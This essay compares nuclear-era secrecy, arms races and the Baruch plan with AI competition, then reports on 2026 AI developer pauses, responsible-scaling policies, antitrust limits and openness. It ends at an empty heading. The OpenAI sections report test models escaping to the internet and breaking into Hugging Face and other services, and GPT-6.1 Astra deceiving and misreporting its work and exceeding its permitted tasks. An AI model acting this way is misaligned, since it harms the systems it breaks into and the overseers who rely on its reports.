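Measurements of leads in AI cover only a few years, and nobody knows how the contest will end. The early history of nuclear weapons offers a longer record. Between 1939 and 1949, scientists and governments had to decide whether to publish, how fast to work and whether to hand control to an international body. Historians can now read documents from both the American and Soviet sides. This history is still a single case, and a world war shaped most of it.

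### Two attempts to keep fission secret

In December 1938, experiments in Germany showed that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, this causes a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep their results on chain reactions to themselves.

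Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), uses letters and interviews to reconstruct the attempt by Szilard's circle to delay publication. Authors would send papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April 1939, most of the people Szilard's circle had approached were willing. Enrico Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision. Niels Bohr agreed although he doubted that a bomb was practical, and two leading British physicists promised their support.

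Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and on 22 April it published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. One group's decision defeated the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

Joliot believed in open science, but he also had practical objections. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees with no official standing, and he doubted that everyone would follow it. If a competitor published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already made his group's discovery. He called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late.

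A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. Weart says Breit started around June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, dates the proposal to April. Within weeks of Breit's letters, physicists were censoring all American fission research without any government order.

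By then, individual physicists had already held back some important results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later measured this absorption wrongly and chose heavy water instead, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is uncertain, because Germany later decided that a bomb was too large an undertaking anyway.

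Weart attributes the success of the second attempt mainly to the war. German troops were overrunning France, and a leading physicist at Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. British, French and German scientists had also stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so Americans who kept quiet were less likely to lose credit to them. Breit also worked through the journals, and a physicist whose paper they withheld had few other ways to reach readers. AI developers can put papers and weights on their own websites, so a similar agreement would need the developers or a government to enforce it.

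Secrecy about fission research also drew attention to it. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

### A race against a project that was not there

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was centralised, fast and secret. Its scientists were most afraid of Germany in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones and that their government would act on the knowledge. He was roughly right about the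 physicists, but at about this time German officials decided not to make a bomb a priority.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was speaking of that race in the past tense. In November, an Allied scientific mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later noted that this was eight months before the first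 American test. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the spring of 1945.

Work continued partly because nobody could rule out a hidden German project. The bomb had also acquired a purpose beyond deterring Germany. In 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, when it became clear that there was no German bomb to deter.

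The Allies took between one and a half and two and a half years to establish that Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a delay of this kind can keep two companies racing even though both would like to stop. The case shows that a reasonable fear can persist after the reason for it has gone if nobody can check. It does not show that the Manhattan Project would have continued in peacetime, because the war with Japan gave the US government a separate reason to finish.

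The Manhattan Project partly answers the worry that centralisation narrows the range of ideas, because it shows that a single project can try several methods at once if its backers will pay for failures. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the Americans built three plants to separate the type of uranium needed for a bomb, each using a different process. After the war they relied almost exclusively on one of them.

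### What secrecy gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb, and spies had supplied much of the design. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme are fairly similar. The Joint Committee estimated 18 months or more, and OSTI 12 to 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. A Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of the historian David Holloway's work (1995) says "months or even years". By these figures, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb until about 1950 or 1951.

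The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. OSTI drew partly on Holloway, so its estimate is not independent of his. The Joint Committee wrote only two years after the test, without access to Soviet records. It reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945.

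The Soviet project lacked uranium as well as knowledge. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which significantly hampered the Soviets. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. While the uranium shortage held the work back, an earlier start on the design would have saved less time than it seems.

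Stolen knowledge about the atomic bomb was of little use to the Soviet government until it decided to act on it. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin started a small project in 1942 and made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. The most valuable information came from the explosion itself, which showed that a bomb would work. A CIA history calls knowing this with certainty an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets.

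American secrecy also misled Americans about their own lead. Gordin found that the people with the most access to secret information tended to predict the longest wait for a Soviet atomic bomb. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Szilard had guessed six years, and two other physicists had guessed five. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953. Groves knew about the uranium shortage and the ruined Soviet economy, but he seems not to have allowed for spying or for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice civilian needs. Many forecasters also kept saying "five years" as the years passed. A developer that keeps its work secret today may similarly understand its own difficulties but misjudge its rivals' progress.

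### The plan for international control

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, released a plan for international control of atomic energy by advisers led by David Lilienthal. The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Peaceful and military nuclear programmes need the same mines and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of governments that might be hiding those intentions.

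Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do only harmless work, under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would see it happen and would have plants of their own to respond with.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no great power could use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the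 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

Each side asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have stopped its project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A treaty that capped AI model training would raise a similar problem, because the country with the best models would keep them unless the treaty also limited their use.

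A better sequence might still have failed. Holloway says that Soviet policy after Hiroshima was to build a bomb as quickly as possible and to show that American bombs did not frighten Moscow. The Soviet crash programme was ten months old when Baruch presented the American plan. Between Hiroshima and the opening of the negotiations, the two governments had discussed setting up the UN commission but nothing of substance about the bomb. Bohr had hoped that telling Stalin early would lead to cooperation. Holloway was sympathetic to that view when he began his research but came to doubt it, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks a frank warning before Hiroshima might have reduced the mistrust.

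### Joint projects that states did build

Governments have created shared technical organisations when membership gave them something they could not easily get alone. Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the early 1950s. The largest accelerators were too expensive for most of them, and their physicists were leaving for the United States. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so members did not have to give up any weapons and had few secrets to protect.

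Intelsat, which eleven countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to a project with a dominant member. The United States had the technology and at first held about 61 percent of the shares, which determined voting power. Other countries joined because they gained part-ownership and a service they could not yet provide themselves. The United States needed partners because an international telephone network requires stations in other countries. A later agreement reduced American control. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation.

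These two cases support joint AI projects, such as the coalition Forethought proposes, only where the members mainly want access to a shared service. Neither organisation required a major power to give up something it considered essential to its security, whereas Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to do so.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make and cannot be copied. Even though it had the American design, the Soviet Union had more than 600,000 people working in some way on its bomb project by 1951, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. An AI developer with poor security would therefore lose more of its lead than the United States did, and an authority modelled on the 1946 plan could not guard weights as it would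 have guarded plutonium.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is smaller for training new models, which needs advanced chips and large data centres that inspectors could look for. Control of a scarce input can also fail in both fields. Uranium, for example, turned out to be plentiful once governments searched for it. But training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests because they leave no comparable trace in the air. By 1954, Soviet aircraft could collect fallout from American tests and learn that the explosions were thermonuclear.

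The atomic bomb also had a single customer, a government that could order it, keep it secret and decide how many to make. AI companies sell to millions of people, so a halt would cost the companies revenue and deprive their customers of a useful service. Selling to the public also makes some secrets harder to keep. This may help AI developers avoid overestimating their rivals' progress, as the Allies did with Germany's bomb programme, at least for released models.

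A third difference is how leads change over time. A hydrogen bomb needed a fission bomb to set it off, but a fission bomb could not help anyone design a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, so the American lead was somewhat shorter than it had been in 1949. AI models already help to develop their successors. If they help enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and the nuclear record would be a poor guide to how long it lasts.

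The historical record also provides little evidence about loss of control. A bomb has no aims of its own, so nobody in the 1940s had to consider whether more development time would make it follow instructions.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some writers find the comparison useful despite these differences. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, draws parallels with AI in the dual-use technology, the communist rival, the leaking secrets and the shortage of computing power. It also expresses surprise at how much the United States gave the Soviet Union through wartime aid, which suggests looking at ordinary trade as well as theft. Gordin thinks forecasting AGI is harder than forecasting the Soviet bomb was, because the Americans were watching one rival and already knew exactly what it was trying to build.

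Others object to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that doing so could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, even if no race was under way. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that an American sprint would provoke China.

The hydrogen bomb provides some evidence for this view. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, and Beria did nothing. On about 1 February 1950, American newspapers reported Truman's decision to build it. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of the month. Holloway sees a pattern of imitation ("They have this, we must have this") on both sides, though mostly on the Soviet one.

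Truman was announcing a real hydrogen bomb programme, in response to the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1948 because Fuchs had told Moscow about American work on it. Keeping quiet might have delayed the Soviet response, but probably only until another spy reported the programme or Soviet aircraft detected a test.

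## Case reports: developers that slowed down or promised to

AI companies have a short record of restraint, most of it from 2026. Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions and later withdrew the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for a few weeks, and several companies have asked governments to slow everyone down. Most of what outsiders know about these episodes, including the companies' reasons, comes from the companies themselves, and nobody can observe what they or their rivals would otherwise have done.

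### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

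Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before it dropped the promise. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, but would lead to more testing. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. But it still said it was committed to training and deploying models only with adequate safeguards.

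Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It says that if one developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

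This is the argument about careless rivals again, and its strength depends on how much more dangerous those rivals are. Anthropic says only that it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing while others continued would backfire, but that such a situation looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore withdrew its promise before the promise had been tested.

### What replaced the promise

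The new policy contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

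Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, and the present race is close. METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled in a year, so the company may also be near the policy's threshold for a highly capable model. However, METR's figure and the threshold use different baselines.

The policy does make a decision to continue more visible. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those companies. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal risk is small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

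In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. thezvi asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one critic writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to the critic, they contrasted it with vaguer promises not to advance the frontier and told the critic to hold Anthropic to it.

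Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly, and a pause that made the world more dangerous would be nothing to be proud of. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and rivals can't rely much on a promise that lapses when competition becomes intense. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's restraint slows the others only if the company can credibly commit to it. Anthropic's reversal makes the next such commitment harder to believe, whichever company makes it.

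Anthropic has also hoped to influence competitors by example. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practices they hear about. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals hurry. A company could set the same example without being in the lead.

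### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down after an accident in July 2026, when models it was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. As an earlier section described, Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack with an open model. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models also accessed four other services, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations' systems.

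OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume after checking it. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date, while the company used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked.

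OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the total computing budget for those models stayed fixed, monitoring would take a sixth of it. Over a year, that is equivalent to two months' use, so a permanent precaution can slow the work it covers more than a two-week pause does.

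OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found.

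OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

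OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A rival that had slowed down in response to the pause could have held back for those weeks while OpenAI was training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such delays can undermine mutual restraint.

OpenAI presents the first pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This commitment resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew but is less specific, because OpenAI decides what counts as unacceptable when the time comes.

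### The shelved model and the rivals' response

During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

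Nobody has published an estimate of what this decision cost. It may have been good business, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicted that companies would take care to avoid faults of this kind. The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that pleased its users but endangered other people.

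There is little sign that rivals slowed down because OpenAI did. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed a lull at the frontier in August and compared it to a motor race when drivers have to follow a safety car. The companies had no formal agreement, and each may have had its own reason to be careful. Several had suffered similar incidents, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. OpenAI also appears to have announced its first pause only after it had ended, so rivals could hardly have been responding to the announcement.

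METR's assessment shows that Anthropic kept training new models during these months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. A company can't prepare or cancel a launch in two days, so the release is little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a long pause. Anthropic might also have trained faster if OpenAI had not slowed down, but nobody outside the company can know.

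### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

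Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could halve it. But the delay covers only one stage of development, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. If these people stay in their new jobs, the transfer could slow capability research for longer than the delay does.

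Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable successors. The rule addresses one of the risks from internal use, but it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see it begin. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights better. This is stronger evidence than an essay because a company faces legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus.

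The prospectus is not enough to establish why Anthropic delayed. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and the price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see a ruinous cost, but the rise is a poor measure of what they thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of the same day and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

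Employees may also have influenced the decision. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of this reporting.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Like any claim about a lost lead, this estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the delay.

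Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He will extend the present delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. UA.News mentions no matching delay by OpenAI, which published its own proposals a few hours after his essay.

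### From a call for restraint to an accord on audits

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the general direction. None of these statements set a limit on anyone's pace.

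President Trump rejected the idea ten days later in a speech to the United Nations, saying of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed to be using the word as a more flattering name for AI in general. Even so, he was clearly refusing to restrain the industry.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia promised to set up controls and audits in four layers, as Gan describes. The heads of several of these companies had supported a slower pace less than three weeks earlier, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race continues.

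The accord could still help with a later agreement on speed. Auditors who already check a company's safety controls could also report whether it has started a large training run, but only if that agreement gave them the task and let them tell competitors or a regulator what they found.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree among themselves to slow down. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to develop or release products more slowly, customers have less to choose from and the companies have less reason to improve their products. Courts condemn the plainest violations, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering any justification. In other cases, they ask whether the agreement harms competition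 more than it helps.

Neither approach leaves much room for the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad in that profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who claimed that a race would cause a catastrophe would be making a similar argument about a much larger danger.

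Authorities have also acted against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US government sued the main American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required.

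Those agreements delayed improvements that would have protected the public, whereas an AI agreement might delay something harmful. A court or regulator could take that difference into account. European law also allows some restrictive agreements if consumers share the benefits. But a company can't be sure of the outcome in advance, and in the United States the victims of an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses.

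Some forms of restraint are legally much safer. A company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Competitors can usually share safety research, and American law generally protects them when they ask the government for regulation together. The legality of a public promise to slow down if everyone else does is less clear, because a court may infer an agreement from statements and the behaviour that follows them. Anthropic made such a promise in June, according to Tech Trenches, which called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

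Government encouragement would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials gave oil companies no immunity for a scheme to support prices. If the White House Accord had included a limit on speed, the president's presence at the signing would not by itself have made that limit lawful.

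A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a coordinated slowdown, because companies would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with one another. Executives therefore have a legal reason to ask for regulation before they coordinate, but antitrust law gives them no reason to wait before slowing down alone.

### Proposals for a binding limit

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Amodei suggests less drastic legislation in his second essay. The following table compares the limits in both with those in the accord.

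| Measure | Limit on speed | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | No penalties |
| Amodei's proposals | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next | Government power to block training or release |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A pause in advanced development until federal rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies |

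Amodei's waiting period would delay each model's use in AI research, which would slow the process by which each generation helps build the next. If it applied to every American developer, none would fall behind another by complying. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, although people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the safety rules, approve advanced models and enforce the ban. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were among its endorsers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*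 (2026).

The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk has a broader definition, which covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Under that definition, the ban could also apply to AGI, and to an open-weight model that falls short of human performance when released but needs only a little more training to match it.

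On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This resembles "pacing" in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies advance only as fast as safety does. It would require an agreed way to measure how far an AI surpasses people, but current benchmarks can barely rank the leading models.

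Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments can accept a principle more easily than a limit on speed, but they would still have to decide which training runs violate it.

By 2 December none of these proposals had become law, Ya Libnan reports. The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could easily afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses with many small, specialised models could not.

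If he is right, a rule meant to slow developers would also leave fewer of them. Legislators could exempt smaller models, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove the safeguards.

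## Case reports: who gets access to the strongest models

No American law yet limits how fast developers work, but companies and governments already decide who may use the strongest models. OpenAI at first promised to publish its research, then gradually stopped publishing the most valuable parts. Anthropic gave its best hacking model only to defenders it had chosen. An American government order then led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. In China, by contrast, Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 to anyone with enough chips to run it.

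### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founding announcement said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Emails that became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company show that its founders were worried about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

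OpenAI's founders never privately agreed to publish everything. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to do that when it wasn't obvious, and would keep discussing which work to release.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI was announced, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. He argued that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science, although sharing was useful for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

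OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk, so it had a reason to choose messages that helped its case. The exchange is still good evidence that the founders expected to become less open. It does less to excuse the announcement, because the public and the researchers who joined OpenAI could read only the announcement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

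In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and let selected researchers study the risks before the full release. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

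That finding doesn't prove the delay was unnecessary, because spam and propaganda are hard to trace to a particular model. The Brown graduates' model is better evidence of how long a developer can withhold a model that is cheap to copy. Far fewer people could copy a frontier model in 2026, because training one costs vastly more.

OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing its weights. Customers had to use the model through OpenAI's servers, which brought in money for research and let the company stop misuse. A few months later, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, obtained an exclusive licence to the model. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Because both were reasons to withhold these details, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

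OpenAI partly reversed course after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025. Altman wrote in an online discussion that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In August OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss under a licence that permits commercial use, but kept the training data private. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, only through hosted access.

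Hundreds of millions of people could now use OpenAI's models, many of them for free, but outside researchers and smaller competitors could no longer examine and build on its best work. OpenAI's leaders made these decisions themselves, so a company founded as a counterweight to Google ended up with a similar kind of control.

### What Project Glasswing's defenders found and fixed
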